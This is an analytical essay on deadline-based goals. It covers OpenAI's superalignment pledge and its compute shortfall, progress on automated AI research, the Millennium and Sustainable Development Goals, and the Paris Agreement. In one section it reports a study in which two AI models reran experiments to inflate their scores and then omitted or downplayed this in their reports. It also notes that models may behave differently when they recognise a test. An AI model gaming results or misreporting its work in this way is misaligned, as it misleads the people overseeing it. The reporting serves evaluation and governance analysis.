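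Suppose the small model is right 60 percent of the time, and the large model is right 90 percent of the time when trained on correct answers. If the large model reaches 75 percent when trained on the small model's answers, it has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 would mean that it did no better than the small model.

On 22 language tasks, models at the level of GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when their teacher was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The large model had presumably already learned much of what it needed, and the labels only had to elicit it. It also reproduced some of its teacher's mistakes. To discourage this, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded the large model for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised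 the typical recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

The method worked less well on the other two tasks. In chess puzzles, the large model recovered almost none of the gap when trained by the smallest teachers, though it did better when the researchers worked up through models of intermediate size. The method did worst on the task closest to real alignment work, which was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a step in the feedback training that OpenAI used. On that task the large model usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent, and neither the intermediate models nor anything else the team tried closed most of it.

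Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and concluded that existing human-feedback training would probably scale poorly to superhuman models. They also warned that their experiment might be too easy, because the large models had learned from text by humans who could already do the tasks, and a superhuman model may have no such text to learn from. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical paper, traces the main limits to the teacher, which has to be fairly good to begin with, and to the training objective, since too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student worse.

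This was a respectable first year for a research programme. It made a vague worry measurable and found a partial remedy, along with a case where the remedy failed, but it was still a long way from an automated alignment researcher.

### What 20 percent meant

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date." This fixed the amount as of July 2023, so the share would shrink as the company bought more chips. If OpenAI's compute had doubled every year, the pledged amount would have been just over 1 percent of the total by the deadline. The wording was easy to misread, and the South China Morning Post took it to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

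It was also unclear how the company would spread the compute over time. Kahn (2024) reports in the Fortune article *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that nobody told the team whether it would get 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. On another reading, the team might have received 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of its share in the fourth, in which case nobody could have shown a breach before 2026.

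Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20 percent. It drew on the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and they routinely turned down its requests for more between reviews. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. The company had said in its announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so some of the compute could have gone to alignment work elsewhere at OpenAI. Outsiders cannot check, because no published accounts show how the compute was allocated. The sources were anonymous, but Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

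The team depended heavily on Sutskever to argue for its share of compute. In November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever never came back to work, and five of the sources said the compute shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start. Sutskever's departure became public in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members.

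### A failed commitment and an unfinished goal

The commitment failed in May 2024, but the goal's deadline is still seven months away. If a well-supplied team had worked for four years without succeeding, that would be evidence that alignment is very hard, or at least harder than OpenAI had hoped. But OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months, so the episode is almost no evidence of how difficult the problem is. Cancelling Apollo in early 1962, while NASA was still choosing a route, would likewise have revealed little about how hard it was to reach the Moon.

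In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib considers two innocent explanations, that the company had already solved the problem or that it had concluded it would never build anything dangerous. He rejects both because Sutskever and Leike chose to leave when they could easily have moved to prestigious work on making AI more capable. He infers that OpenAI either had abandoned safety for profit or had never meant its warnings.

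Another possibility is that the leadership preferred a different method. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, answered Leike by stressing tests on models under development over theoretical work on future ones. An organization that fixes only its goal may change its methods this way. But they gave no new date or compute commitment for this approach, so nobody could tell whether they had changed the method or given up the goal.

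OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors). Meeting the goal will therefore almost certainly require a breakthrough by next summer, and the team that took it on no longer exists.

### Dates for the researcher

OpenAI has continued to pursue automated research since the superalignment team ended. In October 2025 Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system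 that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organization. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described this as three days of research output, but OpenAI counted the hours the agents ran, regardless of what they achieved. The success rates are more informative. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours without human help, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 percent. Their success rate was 79 percent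 for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

These figures are compatible with the definition, because an intern works under direction and may need help. But the definition includes tasks of a few days without setting a success rate for them. OpenAI also wrote the goal, took the measurements and announced the result itself. Because of the deadline, the company at least had to report something that others could examine.

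The second goal demands more independence, and people at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and judge the results. Outside tests suggest that models still fall short of this goal. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol does not enable fully automated AI research, according to R&D World. In November, Hong tested newer models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). But success rates on OpenAI's tasks doubled in seven months, so the March 2028 deadline could still be met.

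In 2023 OpenAI set a deadline for solving alignment, with an automated researcher as a means to that end. It now has a deadline for the automated researcher but none for alignment. OpenAI points out that an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research, but concedes that it can't assume safety will keep pace with capability. On the same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026).

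In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set his company a goal for one part of its safety work. By 2027, interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, should reliably detect most of a model's problems. This goal is narrower than "alignment solved", so it is better suited to a deadline. But "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year, and nobody can calculate what share of a model's problems a method has found without knowing how many there are.

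Public programmes have mostly avoided such deadlines. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The project funds outside researchers to work on a published agenda of open problems and lets them choose their methods. It has no deadline, so no one can say when it should have succeeded or that it has missed its goal.

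### How well AI does research

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a research discovery from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The group picked a recent paper on a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It gave two models that had never seen the paper 3,000 hours each on specialized chips, without internet access, and asked each to invent a technique that would beat a strong existing baseline.

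GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain. A generous reading would put it at 35 percent, but Sol's technique slowed training and seems to have borrowed its useful part from earlier methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 claimed a gain, but Owen and Bye found that its technique had not improved performance. Newer models that probably knew the paper from their training did better but still didn't match the human method's gain, so the models had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one.

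The study covers one discovery, and scores like these have been rising quickly. Its findings about honesty may matter more for alignment. When the models got stuck, both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Epoch caught this because it had a known method to compare against and people who checked the work closely. An automated alignment researcher would be reporting on problems nobody has solved, so that comparison would be unavailable.

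AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar view from two case studies. Agents make progress where success is easy to verify, but in much AI research it isn't. Alignment may be an extreme example, in which case automation would speed up work on making AI more capable before work on making it safe.

### Whether anyone could check that alignment is solved

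According to a footnote in OpenAI's 2023 announcement, success would require a solution with a case strong enough to persuade researchers in machine learning and AI safety. That is a reasonable standard for a scientific claim, and similar to how mathematicians accept a difficult proof. But these researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, and a company with a product to release would have a strong interest in deciding whose doubts count.

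Testing alone can't settle the matter. If a system behaves well in all of n independent trials, one can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3 in n. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. Those trials would also have to resemble real use, and a capable model that recognizes a test may behave differently in it.

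The measure from the team's own experiment, performance gap recovered, has a related weakness. Calculating it requires a version of the large model trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that those answers won't exist for tasks humans can't evaluate, so the measure can't be calculated for the problem it was meant for.

Parts of the problem are easier to check. One team could plant hidden flaws in a set of models, and other teams could try to find them without being told what they were. If the goal were to find nine in ten of the flaws by a certain date, it would be clear whether the teams had met it, and they could use any method. Success would show only that the methods catch the kinds of flaws people think to plant. It would still be stronger evidence than a developer's assurance, and a low score would be a good reason to delay a release.

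### Why set a date at all

A deadline can be useful even if it is missed. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that if it did not reach high confidence in its solutions, its findings should still help others plan, and the weak-to-strong results do. Leike's team could also cite the pledge when it asked for chips, and outsiders could compare it with the company's conduct. Fortune could report a shortfall because the pledge was more specific than a statement that OpenAI cared about alignment.

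Deadlines also have drawbacks. Three astronauts died in January 1967 when fire broke out in an Apollo capsule during a ground test, and critics blamed schedule pressure, among other causes. NASA stopped crewed flights for 21 months and still met its deadline. A company racing competitors may be less willing to stop, or may lower its standard for "solved" as the deadline approaches, much as Goodhart's law would predict.

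A calendar deadline also suits alignment less well than it suited Apollo. A Moon landing would have been no more dangerous if NASA had been late, but alignment has to be ready before the systems that need it, and forecasts of when those will arrive differ by years. If superintelligence came in early 2027, solving alignment that July would be too late. Tying the deadline to an event would therefore make more sense, for instance by requiring certain results before an automated researcher may work on its successors with little supervision. The developer would then have a reason to deny that the event had happened, so somebody else would need to decide whether it had.

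The promise of resources needs equally careful wording. In August 2026, new security restrictions cut the compute for experiments on OpenAI's Astra models by 59.2 percent in a week, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed compute. OpenAI said that compute "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". Compute promised to safety research is likely to be diverted in the same way unless the pledge states an amount for each quarter and lets an outsider see the accounts. The 2023 pledge did neither, and nobody outside OpenAI could make the company keep it.

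## Goals without enforcement: the Millennium and Sustainable Development Goals

Governments at the United Nations set the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs) for the years to 2015 and the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) for the years to 2030. A government that ignores them faces no court or penalty. Poor countries made faster progress in some fields after 2000, above all in health. Researchers disagree about how much the MDGs contributed to that progress, and they have found little sign that the SDGs changed laws or budgets.

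### Governing through goals

The political scientists Norichika Kanie and Frank Biermann call this approach governing through goals. Biermann, Kanie and Kim (2017), in *Global governance by goal-setting*, list its main features: an inclusive process for choosing the goals, no legal force, weak institutions, and wide leeway in how states respond. Unlike the Paris Agreement, neither set of goals is a treaty. According to *Governance through Global Goals*, by Vijge, Biermann and colleagues, a rule requires or forbids something indefinitely, whereas a goal specifies a result and a date, and depends on enough people wanting to reach it.

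Without enforcement, the SDGs rely mainly on measurement. Their 231 indicators let outsiders compare a country's results with its promises. Governments can also present Voluntary National Reviews of their progress at the UN's annual High-level Political Forum. Vijge and colleagues suggest that a bad report could damage a government's reputation and help its critics at home. These reviews resemble a back-brief, except that the forum can't require a government to revise its plan. Biermann, Hickmann and Sénit (2022), in *Global Governance*, explain that many governments resisted more "prescriptive" reviews, so the UN adopted a procedure meant only to help governments learn from one another.

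The lack of legal force can also make agreement possible. Several countries, including the United States, were very reluctant to accept an SDG on inequality, but all eventually agreed to it. Vijge and colleagues argue that these countries would never have accepted a binding version.

### From eight goals to seventeen

Leaders of 189 countries adopted the Millennium Declaration in September 2000, which led to the eight Millennium Development Goals (MDGs). The goals covered poverty and hunger, primary education, gender equality, child mortality, maternal health, diseases such as HIV/AIDS and malaria, the environment, and a global partnership for development. Many had simple numerical targets for developing countries, such as cutting the death rate of children under five by two-thirds between 1990 and 2015.

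The 17 SDGs apply to every country, have 169 targets, and add subjects such as inequality, good governance and sustainable consumption. The UN has set development goals since 1961, and *Assessing the Impact of Global Goals* describes the SDGs as by far the most comprehensive and detailed.

How each list was written helps explain its length. *Limitations of the Millennium Development Goals*, a review of 90 articles, reports the complaint that a few people drew up the MDGs without properly involving developing countries. For the SDGs, the UN created a working group with 30 seats. More than 70 countries wanted to join, so the UN let them share seats in twos and threes. This gave more governments a stake in the result, but it also gave them good reason to add their own concerns to the list.

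A short list also has drawbacks. Vijge and colleagues cite 2014 work by the development economist Sakiko Fukuda-Parr and others, who argued that the MDGs took some issues from the UN conferences of the 1990s and dropped the rest, changed targets that governments had already agreed, and disrupted work that had just begun. For example, the 1994 population conference in Cairo had called for universal access to reproductive health care. The original MDGs included a target for maternal deaths but none for reproductive health care until the UN added one in 2007. *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)* (Friedman, 2013) mentions a similar worry that focusing on primary enrolment might lower the quality of teaching. A target can have this effect without anyone cheating, as with YouTube's watch time.

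### Progress after a goal and progress because of it

About 12.5 million children under five died in developing countries in 1990, and 5.9 million in 2015. Child mortality was already falling when governments adopted the MDGs, so this drop doesn't show that the goals saved lives. John McArthur, who had managed the project that advised the UN secretary-general on the MDGs, distinguished the fall in deaths from the goals' effect in Brookings' *Seven Million Lives Saved*. By the time the goals expired, few researchers had studied their effect, as Green (2015) complained in *Have the MDGs affected developing country policies and spending*.

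Measuring that effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without the goals. Nearly every country had signed up, which left no comparison group, so the best substitute is to compare each country with its own past.

*Change of pace* (McArthur and Rasmussen, 2018) extended countries' earlier trends to 2015 and compared them with what happened. According to Brookings' summary of the results, *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*, between 20.9 million and 30.3 million more people survived than if the earlier trends had continued, about two-thirds of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Faster progress against HIV/AIDS accounts for 7.7 million of these lives, and against tuberculosis for about 3.2 million. At least 74 million more children finished primary school.

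Most of the uncertainty in the number of lives comes from children under five, who account for between 9.7 million and 18.7 million, depending on which years are used as the baseline. Progress on child mortality was unusually slow in the early 1990s, so progress after 2000 looks faster against a baseline of 1990 to 2000 than against one of 1996 to 2001. An earlier version of the study, McArthur and Rasmussen's *Change of Pace* (2017), stresses that neither comparison tests whether the MDGs caused the improvement.

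Friedman instead looked for the year in which progress changed pace. He took the 19 MDG indicators with enough annual data and fitted each to a line with one possible break:

log(y) = a + b₁t + b₂d + b₃s

Here y is the indicator and t is the year. The variable d is 0 before the break and 1 from then on, and s counts the years since the break. If b₃ is clearly different from zero, the pace changed. Friedman tried every year from 1992 to 2008 as the break and kept the one that fitted best.

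Across all developing countries, the rate of progress showed no significant change for ten indicators, rose in 2000 or earlier for six, including child mortality, and fell for two. It rose after 2000 for only one, the burden of debt payments. Friedman concluded that the MDGs came too late to have started the six earlier accelerations, although they might have helped to sustain them.

The same data can support both views. Suppose that in an imaginary country, 100 of every 1,000 children died before the age of five in 1990. The rate then fell by 1 percent a year until 1995 and by 3 percent a year after that, reaching about 52 in 2015. Friedman's method would date the change to 1995, too early for the MDGs to have caused it. But the average decline from 1990 to 2000 was about 2 percent a year, which would have brought the rate to about 60 in 2015 if it had continued. Compared with that baseline,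 more than eight fewer children in every 1,000 died in 2015. If the baseline is instead the decline from 1996 to 2001, which was already 3 percent a year, there was no improvement during the MDG period.

Even against the stricter baseline, the real data show 9.7 million additional children's lives saved, so progress on child survival did speed up after 2001. Friedman's model could have missed this because it allows only one break in the trend and his data ended in 2010. It also estimates a typical pattern across countries, whereas McArthur and Rasmussen count lives, which gives more weight to places where many children were dying. Friedman acknowledged that progress might have sped up after 2000 in some countries, such as those in sub-Saharan Africa.

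McArthur and Rasmussen object that dating the change in trend is a poor test if progress settles at twice its old pace. They also criticize Friedman's use of the share of people infected with HIV, because it doesn't capture the lives that treatment saved. Pace is also difficult to measure. A fall in child mortality from 200 to 160 per 1,000 is proportionally the same as a fall from 10 to 8, but 20 times as large in absolute terms. McArthur and Rasmussen use proportions for deaths because the last few are harder to prevent. Hailu and Tsukada's *Achieving the Millennium Development Goals* also corrects for progress that doesn't follow a straight line.

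Friedman explains the early improvements by noting that the MDGs collected targets from earlier meetings, including the 1990 World Summit for Children, and that campaigns to meet those targets were already under way. An improvement that began in 1997 therefore can't be a result of the 2000 declaration, but it could be a result of goals that governments set in 1990.

### More effect on language than on laws and budgets

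For the SDGs, researchers have looked more directly at what governments did. A team of 61 scholars reviewed more than 3,000 studies from 2016 to April 2021, looking for effects on global governance, national politics, policy coherence, the inclusion of vulnerable people and countries, and environmental protection. Biermann, Hickmann and colleagues conclude in *The Sustainable Development Goals as a Transformative Force* that the goals mostly affected language.

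Governments cited the SDGs in policy documents, companies used them in reports, and campaigners used them to hold governments to account. Some countries set up new units or committees, but these often reproduced existing priorities. Laws rarely changed, and apart from some local cases, there was hardly any evidence that governments had moved significant amounts of money. Cities were sometimes more active than national governments.

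By 2022, 176 countries had presented a Voluntary National Review. The High-level Political Forum had helped governments learn from one another, but Biermann and colleagues found no robust evidence that this learning had led to major policy changes. The forum had an unclear mandate and few resources, and its members' interests diverged.

This doesn't prove that the SDGs had no deeper effect. Six years is a short time for changes in law, and the team found few broad comparisons between countries. It was also hard to tell what governments would have done without the SDGs, since many reforms they later justified by the goals had begun before 2015.

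### Choosing among the goals

UN members agreed that the SDGs were equally important and indivisible, but in practice they favour some over others, according to Forestier and Kim (2020), in *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals*. The research covered 19 national governments. GlobalGoals' *Prioritisation of SDGs* suggests that without enough guidance, governments may choose goals that fit their existing plans or short-term concerns. International organizations can reinforce those choices through the projects they fund, or counteract them. Paraguay kept the 2030 national plan it had adopted a year before the SDGs and never merged the two.

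Some selection is sensible, since countries have different problems and can't work on everything at once. But the SDGs don't help anyone tell a sensible priority from a convenient one. They were supposed to leave governments free to choose the means, but with 17 goals, 169 targets and no order of priority, they also let governments choose the purpose. A government could justify almost any policy by citing one of the goals.

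The SDGs also do badly on Bungay's test of whether an intent helps people make trade-offs. *Sustainable development goals and indicators*, which covers aligning national budgets with the SDGs, gives the example of a road that could serve the goals on infrastructure and cities but harm those on climate and life on land. A finance ministry can't tell from the goals whether to build it. A shared aim for advanced AI would have the same weakness if it listed everything its signatories cared about.

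### The record up to 2026

The UN can assess trends for 139 of the 169 Sustainable Development Goal targets. Of those 139, 36 percent are on track or making moderate progress, 49 percent are moving too slowly, and 15 percent are worse than in 2015, according to the United Nations' *Key Messages The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026). About 50 of the 169 targets are therefore known to be making at least moderate progress.

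*Why the SDG Report 2026 Is the Most Urgent Wake-Up Call* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) reports a more pessimistic estimate from the Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a UN-backed research network, that the world will meet only 16 percent of the targets. The article describes the other 84 percent as "going downhill", but a country can miss a target while still making progress towards it.

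The UN presents the gains since 2015 as proof that "purposeful global action transforms lives at scale". This again treats progress that followed a goal as if the goal had caused it. Internet access, one of the UN's examples, rose from 40 to 74 percent of the world's population, but it would surely have risen a lot without a UN goal. Another example is that 134 countries have met the child mortality target, but many of them, including most rich countries, had already met it in 2015.

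Measurement has improved greatly since the mid-2010s, when data were missing for half of the SDG indicators. Nearly all now have some data. But official development aid fell by a record 23 percent in 2025, and the UN secretary-general's progress report warns that unmet financing commitments could put many targets out of reach, according to IISD's *Secretary-General's SDG Progress Report Urges Building on Proven Successes* (2026).

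Newer research is slightly more positive about policy. *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance* (Hickmann, Senit and Sun, 2026) introduces seven studies of the SDGs in governments, companies and partnerships. It reports efforts to build the goals into national and local institutions and policies, with large differences between places, and signs that the SDGs are starting to become established. But a government can write a goal into its policy framework without funding it, and a later government can remove it.

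Hickmann and colleagues also describe a backlash, most visibly in Argentina and in the United States under the second Trump administration. In March 2025 a US representative told the UN General Assembly that the country rejected the SDGs. The United States had accepted even the goal on inequality when doing so created no legal obligation, so it had no treaty to leave. Formal UN talks on what should follow the SDGs begin in 2027, according to SDSN's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026).

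### What went with faster progress

The clearest successes of the MDG period came from a short list of goals, had countable results, and had a lot of funding. The evidence is strongest for funding, because comparisons among the MDGs themselves show its role.

Governments and donors set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2001, and it paid out its first grants in 2003. The United States launched its own large AIDS treatment programme the same year. Deaths from these diseases and access to clean water or a toilet, also an MDG target, were both easy to count, at least in principle. Yet progress on water and sanitation sped up in some places and slowed in others. Environmental indicators did not systematically improve any faster, and developing countries lost more than 700,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2015. McArthur and Rasmussen ask which institutions,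 if any, were as responsible for sanitation and hunger as the new health bodies were for disease. Lund University's *Success factors of global goal-setting for sustainable development* reports that the MDGs brought change only in countries with enough resources, administrative capacity and donor support.

It is harder to tell whether the MDGs attracted the money. Friedman dates the upturn in total aid to 1999, a year before the Millennium Declaration, although the goals may have helped keep it growing. By 1997, donors also had an effective drug treatment for HIV to fund.

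The case for a short list is weaker, because it depends mostly on comparing the MDGs with the SDGs. The SDG period has included a pandemic, more wars and falling aid, any of which could have slowed progress even under a shorter list. A separate reason to keep a list short is that governments adopt goals selectively, and with fewer goals to choose from, they have less room to substitute an easy one for a hard one.

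Sanitation is the closest the MDGs came to testing a short, countable goal without a large dedicated fund. In sub-Saharan Africa, the rate of progress nearly doubled after 2000, but it had been so slow that the region had eliminated only 7 percent of the problem by 2015.

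## A temperature target with national pledges: the Paris Agreement

Unlike the Sustainable Development Goals, the Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty with one main aim, which is to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. Each country sets its own pledge to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In October 2026 the UN Environment Programme projected 2.6°C of warming even if every country kept its pledge, according to Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026).

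### How a temperature replaced quotas

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments promised to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but gave no numerical limit. The economist William Nordhaus had suggested in the 1970s that warming of more than 2 or 3°C would take the climate outside its range of the past several hundred thousand years. The European Union adopted 2°C as its limit in 1996. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) note that climate negotiators first agreed on a value in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which cited a "scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Scientists can estimate the damage at each temperature, but how much damage to accept is a political choice.

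Small island states, which rising seas could make uninhabitable, pressed for 1.5°C. The Paris negotiators included both 1.5°C and 2°C. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, reported that 70 to 90 percent of coral reefs would disappear at 1.5°C and more than 99 percent at 2°C. Governments then increasingly treated 1.5°C as the aim.

Unlike the Paris Agreement, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set national emissions limits and no temperature goal. Negotiators gave each industrialized country a binding limit, for an average cut of about 5 percent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Developing countries, including China and India, had no limits. The US Senate had already voted 95–0 against joining a treaty on such terms, and the United States never ratified it. Canada withdrew in 2011, when it was on course to exceed its limit. A country that exceeded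 its limit was supposed to make up the difference in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty, but it could avoid this by refusing a new limit or leaving the treaty.

The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol met their quotas, some by buying credits from others, while global emissions kept rising. At Copenhagen, governments failed to agree on a successor with new quotas and invited countries to pledge their own targets. Those targets fell far short of what limiting warming to 2°C required (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016, *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*), but they came from many more countries, including China, India and the United States. The Paris negotiators kept the national pledges and added a cycle meant to strengthen them.

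### The five-year cycle

The temperature goal applies to the parties collectively, so no country is assigned a share of it. Each party instead submits its own pledge to limit emissions, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC). The treaty requires each party to submit an NDC every five years and to take domestic measures towards achieving it, but not to achieve it. As with the SDG reviews, nobody in the system can make a government revise a weak plan.

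Parties then report every two years on their emissions and progress, with the next reports due on 31 December 2026. Independent experts review the reports and identify areas for improvement, and other governments can ask questions. A committee oversees compliance but cannot impose penalties.

Every five years, the parties compare their collective progress with the temperature goal in a global stocktake. After the first, in 2023, they called for tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and moving away from fossil fuels. The second began in November 2026. A stocktake can show that pledges are too weak overall, but it doesn't assign the shortfall to particular countries.

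The next round of pledges is supposed to respond to the stocktake. Each new pledge must go further than the country's last one and reflect its "highest possible ambition", although the treaty gives no method for measuring that.

### From a temperature to a carbon budget

Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long that the warming it causes depends mainly on the total amount people have ever emitted. A temperature limit therefore implies a limit on the total still to come, which scientists call the carbon budget:

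budget = (temperature limit − warming so far − further warming from other causes) / warming per tonne of CO₂

According to UNEP's latest summary, reproduced in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), five years of emissions at current levels add about 200 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere and raise peak warming by about 0.1°C.

Suppose the limit is 1.7°C. Warming had reached 1.3°C in 2024, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026). If other gases add 0.1°C, carbon dioxide can add 0.3°C, which gives a budget of 600 billion tonnes. The world would use that up in 15 years at the current rate, or in 30 years if emissions fell in a straight line to zero.

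The budget also depends on how much risk people accept. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that the world could emit 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, but only 400 billion for a two-in-three chance.

### Three fair shares that exceed the budget

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it comes from, so physics doesn't determine how countries should divide the carbon budget. In a hypothetical world of three countries, 600 billion tonnes of the budget remain. A is rich, with 20 percent of the people and 45 percent of current emissions. B is middle-income, with 50 percent of the people and 40 percent of emissions. C is poor, with 30 percent of the people and 15 percent of emissions. A has already emitted 230 billion tonnes, B 320 billion and C 50 billion.

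They could divide the budget equally per person, or in proportion to current emissions, on the grounds that nobody can replace power stations and heating systems quickly. A third method also counts past emissions. The three countries have already emitted 600 billion tonnes, so past and future emissions together come to 1,200 billion. Each country gets a share of that total in proportion to its population, minus what it has already emitted.

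| Billion tonnes | By current emissions | Equal per person | Equal per person, counting the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 270 | 120 | 10 |
| B | 240 | 300 | 280 |
| C | 90 | 180 | 310 |
| Total | 600 | 600 | 600 |

If every country used the same method, any of these methods would keep the world within its budget. But if each country chooses the method that gives it the largest share, A claims 270 billion tonnes, B claims 300 billion and C claims 310 billion. The total of 880 billion tonnes is 280 billion over budget, which adds about 0.14°C of warming. No country has cheated or used an absurd argument. A reviewer who checked each pledge against that country's stated principle would find nothing wrong, and would discover the excess only by adding up the pledges.

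### The emissions gap

UNEP makes this calculation every year. In its 2026 report, UNEP estimates that fully implementing the new pledges would cut global emissions by 11 to 15 percent between 2025 and 2035. The lowest path to 1.5°C that UNEP still considers possible requires a cut of 45 percent. Even if countries also kept the pledges that depend on outside help, the gap in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, more than a quarter of all emissions in 2025.

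Under the previous year's benchmark, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. That benchmark was a path on which deep cuts began in 2020 and warming never exceeded 1.5°C by more than 0.1°C, which is no longer possible. On the new path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and has about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That return would require removing roughly 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and UNEP is unsure this can be done. UNEP was open about the change and had good reason to make it, but years of missed cuts still led to an easier benchmark and a smaller measured gap.

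The projected temperatures have also changed from one report to the next. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) and Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* give the earlier figures:

| Projected warming this century | Under current policies | If countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 report | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 report | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
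| 2026 report | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

If countries also met their longer-term net-zero pledges, warming would be 2.1°C, according to *'Overshoot is not surrender'* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

Projected warming has fallen since the Paris Agreement, but by less than UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026) suggests. The document, a draft for that November's UN climate talks, cites a fall from above 4°C to about 2.6°C as a sign that the agreement is working. The first figure comes from the more pessimistic projections made before Paris, and the second assumes that every government fulfils its pledges. UNEP has put the outlook at the time of Paris at 3 to 3.5°C, and current policies lead to 2.8°C.

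Even that smaller improvement isn't all due to the agreement, just as progress after the Millennium Development Goals wasn't all due to the goals. Some of the fall between the 2024 and 2025 reports came from changes in UNEP's methods. Wind and solar power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, helped by falling costs and by subsidies that began long before 2015. *A Strategy for International Climate Negotiations*, from a website that campaigns for a carbon price, argues that older forecasts looked so bad because they followed a boom in Chinese coal use, which China then curbed because of smog. This can explain only part of the change, since China's coal use later rose to new records.

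UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. The agreement may have encouraged some of those policies, but governments might have adopted others anyway.

### Pledges after the Antalya talks

By 9 November 2026, 163 parties had submitted pledges for the new round, but these barely changed the outlook for warming. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that makes its own projections, left its estimate of warming under countries' 2030 and 2035 targets at 2.6°C. It says overall progress has stalled for five years, with advances in some countries cancelling out reversals in others.

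A country can also make a weak pledge and keep it easily. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj points out that countries on track for their targets have typically set them well above where their emissions were already heading (Rogelj, 2026). A review that compared results only with pledges would rate such a country above one that promised a lot and narrowly missed.

The United States left the agreement in January 2026, for the second time. UNEP had estimated that the withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to projected warming, and Climate Action Tracker puts the effect at 0.06 to 0.07°C. The direct effect is small because the calculation leaves other countries' pledges unchanged. The total effect would be larger if those countries responded by doing less.

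COP31, the annual UN climate talks, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November without an overarching political agreement (Das, 2026, *COP31 ends with no major deal*). The proposed pact lacked clear references to cutting fossil fuel use or increasing climate finance. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on language about fossil fuels that many developing countries would not accept. They wrote for Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries.

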